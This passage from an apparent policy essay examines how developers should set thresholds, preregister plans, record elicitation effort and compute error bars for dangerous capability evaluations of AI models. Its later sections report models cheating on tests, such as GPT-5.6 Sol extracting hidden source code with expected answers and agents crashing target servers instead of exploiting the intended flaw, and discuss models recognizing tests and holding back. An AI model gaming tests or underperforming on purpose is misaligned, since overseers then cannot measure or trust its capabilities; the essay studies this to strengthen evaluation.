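- It raises novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.
- Red-teamers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time.
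- Internal testing finds a "major" increase in threat for at least four scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks the model needs stronger protections.

Under this rule, a model could beat the experts on every benchmark, raise novices' performance by 50 points and still stay in the lower tier. The developer might defend that outcome by arguing that the safeguards held. Critics could reply that the rule mixes what the model can do with how well the developer controls it. If the developer publishes the rule before testing, both sides can debate it before anyone knows which side the results will favor.

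### Preregistration and PREP-Eval

To preregister a study, researchers file their plan in a time-stamped repository before they collect data, so that others can later compare the plan with the report. For a dangerous capability assessment, preregistration would prevent a developer from quietly moving a threshold after seeing the score. Read literally, STREAM asks a developer only to state whether it preregistered its interpretation, so a developer could earn full credit by saying that it didn't.

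*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out how preregistration could work for AI evaluations in general. The protocol has six phases: goals, evaluation design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Evaluators preregister at the end of the planning phase, once they have chosen and justified their methods and specified the analysis. They can make the plan public or share it only with a review board or another trusted party, and can remove sensitive details.

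Evaluators may deviate from the plan, for example if a pilot shows that the instructions are unclear, or if a first look at the data leads them to change the analysis or exclude some results. They have to record each change and the reason for it, then file a final report that explains the deviations alongside the original plan. Carro and colleagues use this flexibility to answer the objection that preregistration prevents exploration. In their view, preregistration only shows which decisions the evaluators made in advance. They accept that it means more work at the start, but think careful planning avoids surprises that would take even more work to deal with later.

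Dangerous capability tests need some of this flexibility, because testers find the best prompts and tools by trial and error. Guidance for outside evaluators from NAAIMES (2026), an international network, has them set their objectives and select their evaluations before they design the protocol and experiment with elicitation. Repairing a broken tool during a pilot is harmless, whereas dropping questions after learning that the model answered them correctly could hide a dangerous capability. PREP-Eval requires the same thing in both cases, that evaluators document and explain the change. A stricter standard could let evaluators adjust the test during pilots but require them to keep the questions and thresholds unchanged once the full run begins.

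PREP-Eval also doesn't cover how to use the results to decide on deployment. A developer could follow every step without registering a rule about what counts as dangerous, so a standard would have to add one. Carro and colleagues say the protocol is less suited to human uplift studies and to evaluations on very short timelines, presumably including SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* warns that preregistration doesn't guarantee greater construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

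If the plan is private, outsiders also can't tell whether the developer has edited it. According to *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding proposal, the Evaluation Cards project mentions publishing a hash of the plan, a short code that would change if anyone altered the document. This would reveal later edits without revealing the plan. However, a developer could publish hashes of several plans and disclose only the one that fits its results, unless the registry requires it to account for every plan it files.

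### How closely clinical trials followed their registered plans

Medicine has had trial registration for much longer, and its record shows what can happen when nobody enforces the plans. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, which requires authors to report the outcomes they planned to measure and to declare any changes. For each of the 67 trials, the team compared the published outcomes with those in a protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. One researcher extracted the data, another checked them, and a senior colleague repeated the extraction. The team counted a changed outcome as correct if the authors had declared the change, whatever their reasons.

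Even by this lenient measure, 58 of the trials (87%) had discrepancies that called for a correction. The trial reports correctly gave 76% of the planned primary outcomes, the main results a trial is designed to measure, and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without saying so, an average of 5.4 per trial, and declared only about 14% of all their additions.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had the best record on primary outcomes, at 96%, but it rejected all 20 letters about its trials and said it used its own judgment about which outcomes to report. *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all five letters about its trials but suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if the main results stayed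 the same.

These figures don't show that registration is useless. COMPare had no comparison group of unregistered trials, and the team didn't assess whether the discrepancies misled doctors or harmed patients. *Preregistration Works*, a preprint on animal studies, concludes that preregistration encourages better and more consistent reporting, although undisclosed deviations remain common. Registration alone probably brings some benefit, but we can't assume that researchers will keep to their plans or disclose when they don't.

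Checking is feasible for AI. Goldacre's team took between one and seven hours to check each trial, and there are far fewer frontier models than clinical trials. But outsiders would need access to the plans, and even in medicine only 43% of the trials had a publicly available pre-trial protocol. Getting errors corrected may be harder. A medical journal is at least separate from the researchers whose work it publishes, whereas an AI developer publishes its own system card, so someone else would need the power to make the developer issue a correction.

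### Room for judgment

Developers can object that no rule written in advance can cover everything relevant to judging danger. Experts watching novices work with a model might notice something alarming that the scores don't reflect, or two mildly worrying results might be serious together. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a process that leaves room for such judgment. An internal group of safety leaders reviews whether safeguards are sufficient and can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

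This is a good objection to a rule that would automatically decide whether a developer may release a model, but a much weaker one to publishing indicative thresholds, like those OpenAI already had for internal use. Such thresholds would show how the developer expects to interpret a result without binding the developer to that interpretation. If a model scored above a published threshold and the developer still judged it safe, the developer would have to explain why. STREAM similarly lets developers change their interpretation after preregistration, as long as they acknowledge the change.

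Indicative thresholds would work best for tests that a developer repeats with each new model. OpenAI uses a growing set of automated evaluations to keep up with frequent updates, alongside expert-led "deep dives". It could publish the automated scores that would lead to a deep dive and leave the experts free to interpret what they find.

Non-binding thresholds offer little protection on their own, since a developer can explain away every result that exceeds them, set them too high, or choose a convenient threat model. But after several releases, outsiders could count how often the developer had set its thresholds aside and see whether it had ever done so to be more cautious.

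## Recording how hard the evaluator tried

A developer can set a sensible threshold, keep to it, and still reach the wrong conclusion if its testers didn't get the model to show what it can do. Suppose the developer treats any score below 60% as ruling out a skill, and the model scores 45%. The model may lack the skill, or it may have refused some of the questions, struggled with a broken tool or run out of tokens. The score alone doesn't show which.

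In its guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) gives many examples of what it calls "spurious" failures. For instance, the test software cuts off part of the instructions, or the model submits an answer without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left. A bug fix or a little extra training would remove such a failure, so someone who wanted the capability could probably get it. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions research in which better elicitation improved performance about as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training.

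How hard the testers tried matters most when a developer wants to conclude that its model isn't dangerous, because weak elicitation can make a capable model score low. It can't explain a high score, although leaked answers can.

### What an effort record contains

STREAM already asks for some of this information under elicitation. A fuller record would contain:

| Item | What the tester records | What a reader can judge from it |
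|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version and the provider that ran it | Whether this is the model that the developer released |
| Safeguards | Whether they were on or off, and any attempts to get around them | Whether refusals lowered the score |
| Prompts | The final wording, or a redacted example | Whether the model had clear instructions |
| Tools and scaffolding | Command line, browser, code for managing long tasks | Whether an attacker could easily do better |
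| Token budget | The limit per attempt, plus any limits on steps, time or cost | Whether the model ran out |
| Attempts | Independent runs per task, and answers allowed within each run | Whether a rare success had a chance to appear |
| Further training | What the tester trained the model to do, if anything | Whether the result also applies to someone who has stolen the weights |
| Staff time | Working days, and the testers' expertise | Whether anyone had time to find and fix failures |
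| Discarded settings | Each change, the reason for it and its effect | Whether the developer reported its best setup |

Evaluators can easily overlook which provider runs the model. *Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities depending on the provider. For example, one provider may allow less text at a time or store the model's weights at lower precision.

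Staff time is a crude measure of effort. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft", so an experienced team may achieve more in a day than newcomers do in a week.

Outsiders can't check whether a developer chose its strongest setup unless the developer reports the settings it discarded. METR wants testers with several versions of a model or its tools to use the one that performs best, or to run a selection of them and justify that selection. AISI's researchers already report negative as well as positive results to each other, partly to avoid repeating work.

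The record also needs a date, since better tools may appear after the model's release. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes testing models both before and after deployment.

### Separate questions for tuning and for the final score

Trying many settings creates a problem of its own. Testers who adjust the prompts while watching the score they will report may end up with settings that suit only those questions. They could also stop adjusting while the score is still conveniently low. The international network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets with no overlap:

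1. The exploratory set has only about two to five items. The testers experiment on it by hand and read how the model responds.
2. The tuning set typically has 70 to 80% of the items. The testers use it to try out prompts, sampling settings and levels of reasoning effort. They log what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results.
3. The evaluation set has the remaining 20 to 30%. The testers don't look at it during tuning, and the reported score comes only from these items.

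The network says that using the same data for tuning and for the final score is among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. For most benchmarks, the worry is that the score will be too high. In a dangerous capability assessment, a score that is too low is worse, so the log may help more than keeping the two sets of data separate. If the log shows that the score on the tuning set was still climbing when the testers stopped, a reader knows that the testers could have gone further.

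The split also makes the final score less precise. If SecureBio used a quarter of its 322 virology questions for the evaluation set, the score would rest on about 80 questions, and its margin of error would be about 11 percentage points instead of five. The nine-point gap between o1 and o3 could then easily be due to chance. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is typically what matters. Tuning on 100 questions and reporting on the other 222 would keep the margin below seven points.

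Some tests are too small to split. One of AISI's cyber tests, The Last Ones, is a single long attack on a simulated corporate network, so testers would have to tune on other tasks that resemble it. METR takes this approach in a separate protocol from March 2024. It suggests starting with the public part of its task suite for tuning and keeps separate tasks for the final test (METR, 2024).

The network's guidance is for existing automated tests. It leaves out agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools over many steps, though it says many of the same practices apply. A standard for dangerous capability assessments would need to cover agentic evaluations, because agentic cyber tests provide the clearest evidence that a small token budget can lead evaluators to underestimate what a model can do.

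### Repeated attempts

If a model solves a task in 5% of independent attempts, the chance that it fails 50 times in a row is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so it has about a 92% chance of solving the task at least once. With ten attempts, its chance of solving the task at least once is about 40%. One developer could correctly report 5% and another 92% for the same model on the same task if the first reported the success rate per attempt and the second allowed 50 attempts.

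This calculation assumes that every attempt at the task has the same 5% chance of success. An average of 5% across 100 tasks could also mean that the model always solves five of them and never solves the other 95, in which case 50 attempts at each task would solve no more tasks than one attempt. The record should therefore include results for each task.

The realistic number of attempts depends on the threat model. An attacker can often tell at once whether a computer exploit has worked, and try again if it hasn't, but someone growing a virus may lose weeks on a failed experiment without learning what went wrong. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much such feedback matters on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Letting the model submit further answers raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage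 points when the software told it whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when it didn't. Even the lower figure counts a question as solved if any of the model's answers was correct, whereas a real user would have to know which answer to trust.

### Larger budgets in cyber tasks

Testers can also let each attempt run for longer. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual on some of their private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps. A compaction tool let AISI's models keep track of earlier work that no longer fitted into their context. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

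AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Later gains therefore cost more and more, but an attempt at the 50-million limit still cost only about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At that average, the group with $15,000 in STREAM's invented threat model could afford 50 attempts at a cyber task for about $500. AISI cautions that its samples were too small for precise success rates and that it couldn't fully separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it.

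McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, later looked at results for ten models on 71 cyber tasks in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a security flaw. Each model had five runs at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per run, and learned whether it had succeeded. All ten were still improving at the limit. However, the paper reused data that AISI had already collected, so it isn't independent confirmation. Its test for "still improving" is also easy to pass. The success rate only has to grow by 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of the budget, or about 0.3 points between 25 and 50 million tokens. With 355 runs per model, two successes in that range are enough.

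AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives a better idea of the size of the effect, using the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on cyber tasks from roughly two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since AISI gave 12 hours as the length of the longest task in the suite. But AISI also observed the effect directly on The Last Ones, a test that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with less than 30 million tokens, so a developer that stopped every run at 10 million would have reported that no model could do it.

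The budget matters much less for some other tests. McFadyen and colleagues also used five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, nearly doubling an already large budget also added 0.3 points. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. None of the benchmarks specifically tests whether a model can help with biological weapons, so it isn't clear how far the cybersecurity findings apply there.

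### Disclosing effort or requiring a minimum

A standard could require only that developers disclose their effort, and even that would change current practice. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources of benchmark results, including system cards, company announcements and leaderboards. Of these, 42 gave no token budget and 34 didn't state how many independent runs each task had. Most of these results come from general benchmarks, so they are only indirect evidence of how developers report dangerous capability tests. The disclosure can be short. For one set of cyber results, AISI states that three of the models averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and five runs up to 100 million.

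A reader who learns that a model had 2.5 million tokens still doesn't know how it would have done with 50 million. AISI and McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets. This needn't take much more compute than the longest runs alone, because testers can record how many tokens the model had used when it succeeded and use that to calculate the scores at smaller budgets.

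But a developer could give a model only 100,000 tokens for a task that takes an expert a day, report this accurately, conclude that the model can't do the task, and still comply in full.

METR's guidelines show what a minimum level of effort could look like. The tester must give the model the best available tools and at least basic training in following instructions and using those tools. The tester then runs the model on a set of development tasks and sorts its failures into three types. Spurious failures need fixing. Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. Tradeoffs are easy to fix on one task, but the fix might make the model worse at others.

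The tester can stop once it has met two conditions. First, it must have fixed or allowed for every spurious failure. Second, it must have either addressed all the major types of failure or addressed the top five causes and found that new ones keep appearing. On the final test, the tester must rerun or repair any attempt that failed spuriously, or count it as a success. A third party can read the transcripts to check that the rules allow the remaining kinds of failure. The researchers also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally another team later tries to prove them wrong.

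METR's stopping rule refers to the causes of failure, so it doesn't need updating whenever models learn to use more tokens. But it depends on judgment, so a developer could label an inconvenient failure "real" and not try to fix it. METR hadn't carried out a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

A minimum number of tokens would be easier to enforce but would soon be out of date. According to AISI, larger budgets rarely changed the results of cyber tests until about November 2025. A regulator that required 2.5 million tokens before then would have been following good practice, because AISI used that limit itself. A year later, developers could have cited the same rule to defend tests that were far too short.

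Giving every model the same budget doesn't solve this either. Equal budgets need not mean equal elicitation, partly because testers can spend the same tokens in different ways. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single long run with ten shorter runs that shared its budget, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. The shorter runs raised the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%. But on FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems, three of the newest models did worse with ten runs than with one.

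A prompt that works well for one model may confuse another. So the international network wants evaluators to score every model's answers in the same way, but lets them vary prompts and settings when the aim is to find out what each model can do. Varying them makes it harder to tell exactly why two scores differ. A developer could report one result under shared settings, to allow comparison, and another under the best settings it found, to judge danger.

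Equal budgets can also hide progress between models. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a new model can look similar to its predecessor on a small budget even if it would do far better on a larger one. This weakens claims, like those in several 2026 system cards, that a model is no more capable than an earlier one. To support such a claim, a developer would need to show that the two models still perform similarly as the budget grows.

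AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which depend on whether a model has stopped reaching harder tasks as its budget increases. A procedural standard could use this to limit what developers may claim. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget tested, the developer would have to call the score a lower bound and couldn't use it alone to rule out the capability.

A flat curve wouldn't prove that a model had reached the limit of its ability, because a limit on steps or a poor way of handling long tasks can also flatten it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, leveled off early on The Last Ones, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had probably reached the limit of its ability. Someone would have to read the failed runs to rule out a fault in the setup. The condition on claims therefore works best together with METR's review of failures, and it can be strict without setting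 a number of tokens. It would mainly burden small outside evaluators, who may have less computing budget and time than a developer.

### When a model recognizes the test

More tokens and better tools may not help if a model behaves differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. An artificial scenario or an obviously simulated network can reveal the test. The model might then refuse, put in less effort or behave more carefully than it would with a real user. This can happen even when the testers do everything they can, so it is a separate problem from a developer deliberately holding back on elicitation.

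The international network asks evaluators to report any statement by a model that it is being tested, and to discuss how this could affect the validity of the results. Evaluators can find these statements by reading transcripts, searching for keywords or having another AI model scan the text. If they use a scanner, they should compare its labels with human labels on a representative sample.

The network doesn't prescribe a format for this. A standard could require the evaluator to record:

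- how many runs contain such a statement, out of how many it searched;
- how it searched, and how often the scanner agreed with human readers;
- whether it could see the model's reasoning or only its final answers;
- which features of the task the model mentioned;
- the scores with and without the runs in question.

The last item needs careful interpretation. If the model scores lower in runs where it mentions being tested, it may be holding back, but those tasks may also be harder, or so artificial that any model would notice. If the evaluator can remove the details that reveal the test without changing the difficulty, rerunning the same tasks without them would give a better comparison.

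A count of zero isn't reassuring by itself. As the network points out, a model may recognize a test without saying so, and researchers are still working out how to measure that. A developer can check whether its elicitation would uncover a hidden ability. METR suggests trying the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a particular password. If the testers can't recover the model's known ability without the password, their low scores for other models deserve less trust. If they can, that is only modest evidence that the procedure would uncover abilities other models hide, because a model that holds back on its own may not respond to the same methods as one trained to do so.

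## Baselines, scoring rules and statistical uncertainty

Once testers have found a model's best settings, they have a score, say 60%. Whether that score is alarming depends on how well people do on the same test, how much of the score was luck, and what the testers counted as a correct answer.

### Who took the test, and under what conditions

McCaslin and colleagues note that model reports may claim a score "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were. The threat model should determine who they are. If the worry is that a model could stand in for a virologist whom the attackers can't hire, the baseline should come from virologists. Besides the size of the group, its qualifications and the time it had, the developer should document:

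- how it recruited the people, since ten colleagues from one laboratory may all know the same techniques;
- whether they could use the internet, reference books or software;
- what it paid them, and whether correct answers earned them more (on a flat fee, people have little reason to spend another hour on a hard question);
- whether they took the same test as the model, with the same questions, answer format and grading.

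Mistakes in setting the human baseline can distort the comparison in either direction. If participants are rushed or badly paid, they score low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Handpicking leading specialists raises the human score, so a model that outperforms most working scientists can still look unremarkable.

The last item on the list is easy to get wrong. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's results, the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. SecureBio's experts often answered only some of the questions. If those questions were in their own specialty, their average isn't comparable with that of a model that had to answer everything. McCaslin and colleagues report that some test designers have found that models can make up for limited knowledge with strong writing on open-ended questions. A scientist who writes brief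 notes could score lower than such a model despite knowing at least as much, so graders need a strict rubric and shouldn't know which answers came from a person.

A baseline also has a margin of error. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says baselines should be statistically robust. Suppose the expert average of 62% in STREAM's invented example came from 12 people whose scores had a standard deviation of 15 points. The average would then be uncertain by almost ten points either way, and a model at 55% or 70% would be hard to distinguish from the experts.

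Sometimes a human baseline isn't feasible. Few developers could pay 30 specialists to spend 20 hours each on a simulated attack. A developer can instead use other comparisons, such as an earlier model's score or the score that random guessing would produce. For long tasks, the developer can also record how long one or two experts needed and use that time as a measure of difficulty.

### The margin of error on a short test

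*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024, Anthropic) explains how to calculate the part of a score's uncertainty that comes from chance. It treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set that the designers could have used. If n independent questions are each marked right or wrong, and a model gets a share p of them right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score.

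Anthropic's private set of questions about biological weapons had 33 items. For a score of 60% on 33 independent questions, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/33), or about 0.085. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 17 points, either way, from 43% to 77%. Halving its width would take four times as many questions.

An interval this wide can undermine a decision rule. Suppose a developer concludes that a model lacks a skill if it scores below 60%. A model that scores 50% on 33 questions falls below that threshold, but its interval extends to 67%. To be 95% confident that the model would score below 60% on the larger set of questions, the developer could accept at most 14 correct answers, or 42%. A procedural standard could let the developer choose the threshold but require it to compare the upper end of the interval, rather than the score itself, with that threshold.

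The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which applies to averages over large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper, advises against this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. At a score of 60%, the choice of method hardly matters, since the Wilson interval, a textbook alternative, runs from 43% to 75%, close to the formula's interval. The choice matters much more for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model answers 32 of 33 questions correctly, the formula's interval extends to 103%.

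With no successes at all, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the testers were certain that the model could never succeed. They should instead work out how high the true success rate could be before so many failures became very unlikely. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. This equals 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. So a model that has failed all 20 attempts still has a 95% upper bound of about 14% on its success rate. (This is a one-sided bound. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would be about 17%, so a report should name the kind it uses.)

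A success rate of 14% would still give an attacker who could make ten independent attempts a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Getting the upper bound on the success rate below 1% takes 299 attempts without a success. The same arithmetic applies to trials with people, so if none of ten participants completes a task, the upper bound is 26%.

### Related questions and repeated runs

These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but many tests contain groups of related questions. In another of STREAM's invented examples, a test has 48 questions, each with an average of six laboratory steps to check for errors, for a total of 288 steps. A developer that treated the steps as independent would report a margin of about six points on a score of 60%. But one mistake about an experiment may lead a model to get every step in that question wrong. If the model always gets either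 all or none of the steps in a question right, the test has only 48 independent observations and the margin is 14 points.

The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for how correlated the scores within each group are. Miller calculated it for Anthropic models on tests that weren't about dangerous capabilities. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On a math test that repeats the same questions in several languages, it was almost twice as large.

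Repeated runs also produce answers that aren't independent. In one of Miller's examples, the questions range evenly in difficulty from ones the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right. With 33 such questions and one run, the margin is 17 points. Ten runs yield 330 answers, and treating them as answers to 330 different questions would give a margin of five points. The correct method is to average the ten answers to each question, then calculate the standard error across the 33 averages, which gives a margin of 11 points. Even an unlimited number of runs would leave a margin of about ten points, because 33 questions are a small sample.

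Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to reduce the variation, unless testers want to study the model at that temperature. Lowering it can shift the average score or increase the variation between questions.

Researchers haven't agreed on how many times to run each task. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a study that ran 14 models five times on each task. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proposes a statistical model that, when fitted to five trials per task, tracks the results of 80 trials. That could help outside evaluators with small budgets, although extra trials of the same tasks can't make up for having too few tasks.

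The margin of error matters most when a developer claims that a new model is no more capable than an old one, as several system cards did in 2026. If both models score 60% on 33 questions, the standard error of the difference is √(0.085² + 0.085²), or about 0.12. The 95% interval for the difference extends 24 points either way, so equal scores are compatible with a large improvement.

When both models have answered the same questions, Miller recommends comparing their scores question by question. Models tend to do well on the same questions, and this comparison removes that shared variation. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error shrinks from 24 to 17 points. On SecureBio's 322 virology questions, the same correlation would cut the margin of error on o3's nine-point lead over o1 from about 7.5 points to 5.3. A developer should already have the question-level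 results for its own earlier model, so a standard could reasonably require this comparison. It could also require the developer to state the smallest improvement the test could have detected.

### Accuracy on these questions or on questions like them

In Miller's example, the 11-point margin after ten runs applies to the larger set of questions from which the 33 were drawn. If the developer only wants to know how well the model does on those 33, the margin is about four points, because the selection of questions no longer adds uncertainty.

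NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all potential questions similar to them. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An attacker's questions will differ from the developer's 33, so a claim about danger needs generalized accuracy, with its wider interval.

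Keller and colleagues also propose estimating generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models, which AI evaluators rarely use. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. The analysis therefore uses all the AI models' answers to estimate how difficult each question is.

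The researchers compared statistical mixed models with simpler methods, using 22 frontier models and three common benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to a summary by NIST, the mixed models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy but with narrower intervals. The mixed models require more assumptions about the data, though analysts can check some of these.

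The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and the other about whether logical statements are valid. On the table problems, their results were more consistent for each question but varied more between questions, a difference the averages alone don't show. In a dangerous capability assessment, the method could distinguish a model that reliably gets the same half of the steps right from one that gets each step right only some of the time.

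On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for AI models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the ratings may be wrong even for people. If the first explanation is right, a model that beats an expert baseline on one set of questions could still fail at parts of the job that experts find easy, and the reverse could also happen.

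None of the three benchmarks tests dangerous capabilities, and a developer with a private set of questions would usually have results from only a few of its own models, which give much less information about question difficulty than 22 models do. So a procedural standard shouldn't require mixed-effects models, but it can require every developer to state which of the two accuracies its interval describes.

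### When a model cheats

Before testers calculate an interval, they must decide what counts as a success. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in two of five attempts. The question scores 0.4 if the attempts are averaged, 1 if one correct attempt is enough, and 0 if a majority must be correct. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that these rules measure different things and asks evaluators to document which one they used.

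Excluding responses also changes scores. In one of STREAM's invented examples, the graders exclude 7% of responses because they can't agree on a grade. If the model scores 60% on the rest, counting the excluded responses as wrong would give an overall score of 56%, and counting them as right would give 63%.

The effect was far larger when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The test consisted of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. METR uses the results to estimate a time horizon like AISI's, but at a 50% success rate instead of 80%. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in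 any other public model it had tested with the same type of software. Its estimate depended heavily on how it scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

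METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The interval for the usual method ends at 40 hours, well below the other two estimates, because it covers only sampling error under one scoring rule, not uncertainty about which rule to use. The interval for the estimate that discards the attempts is so wide because discarding them left no data for several informative long tasks.

The rule can also affect how models rank. With cheating counted as failure, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer. A ranking under another rule would be fair only if METR rescored the other models' cheating in the same way. METR concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

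Counting cheating as failure makes sense for ranking models by honest work. It is the least cautious option for ruling out a dangerous capability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly. Counting cheating as success can overstate capability, since finding a leaked answer in a test environment is little evidence that the model could do the work where no such answer exists.

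How to score runs that succeed through cheating may depend on the threat model. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old test records at CAISI for unnoticed cheating. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, at least 4.8% of runs had succeeded through cheating. The models had crashed the target server with a generic denial-of-service attack instead of exploiting a particular security flaw. That is a failure if the threat is data theft, but it is what an attacker would want if the goal were to take a service offline. On two other benchmarks, cheating accounted for at least 0.1% to 0.3% of runs, depending on the type. These are minimum figures because the search may have missed some cases.

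Unclear instructions can cause some evaluation cheating. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI's own instructions had been inconsistent. On one cyber benchmark, CAISI hadn't told models not to look up the answers online. On CVE-Bench, its overly strict wording ruled out downloading the target's source code, which human researchers often do. CAISI rewrote the rules and advises evaluators to enforce them by discarding rare violations or automatically marking common ones as failures.

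A procedural standard could require the developer to decide before the full run how it will treat cheating, state how many runs were affected, and publish the score under all three treatments. If the three scores would lead to different conclusions, the developer should fix the loophole and rerun the affected tasks. If the pre-release schedule doesn't leave enough time for that, the developer shouldn't use the result to rule out the capability.

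### What a standard can require of any test

Most of these reporting duties don't depend on what a test is about. A standard could require every developer to report:

- the number of questions, tasks or participants, and how many independent groups they form;
- the number of runs for each item, with results by item;
- a 95% interval and the method behind it, with an upper bound wherever there were no successes;
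- the rule for combining attempts, and the treatment of cheating and excluded answers;
- a comparison, with its own margin of error.

A minimum number of tasks would be harder to apply everywhere, since a test like AISI's The Last Ones has only one. Twenty runs can show how often a model breaks into that simulated network, but one network is too small a sample to estimate how the model would do on others. The standard could let a developer that tested one network report a success rate for that network, but require other evidence for any broader claim.

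### Whether the tasks represent the threat

An evaluation can report a narrow confidence interval and still measure the wrong quantity. Generalized accuracy covers the larger set of questions similar to those in the test, which Miller calls "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". Those questions may have little to do with what an attacker needs. In practice, designers write questions they know how to write and grade. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated scoring can push evaluators toward testing abilities that a machine can easily score.

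STREAM gives an example of a laboratory test and acknowledges that about 30% of the questions concern techniques most attackers probably wouldn't use. Suppose a model scores 60% overall. If it scored 90% on those questions, it scored 47% on the rest. If it scored 20% on them, it scored 77% on the rest. Adding thousands of questions in the same proportions would shrink the confidence interval around 60% to almost nothing but wouldn't show which case was true.

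In this example, the developer can at least report the two parts separately, because it knows which questions are irrelevant. It can't report results for a skill the test leaves out. If the attackers' main obstacle is obtaining a virus sample, analyzing answers about growing viruses can't show whether the model would help them get one.

Some other errors outside the interval are easier to investigate. Princeton University quotes NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks as saying that a statistical analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format. Testers can rerun the questions with reworded prompts and see how much the score changes. Faulty answer keys are another source of error. When the Princeton researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer-service benchmark, almost all the AI agents they had tested scored better at predicting their own failures. Experts can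 find such errors by checking a sample of the answers.

There is no comparable check on whether the tasks match the threat, because nobody can observe a representative sample of real attacks carried out with the model's help. Specialists have to compare the tasks with the threat model and judge what is missing. A standard can require the developer to name those specialists' fields and publish their reservations, but it can't quantify them.

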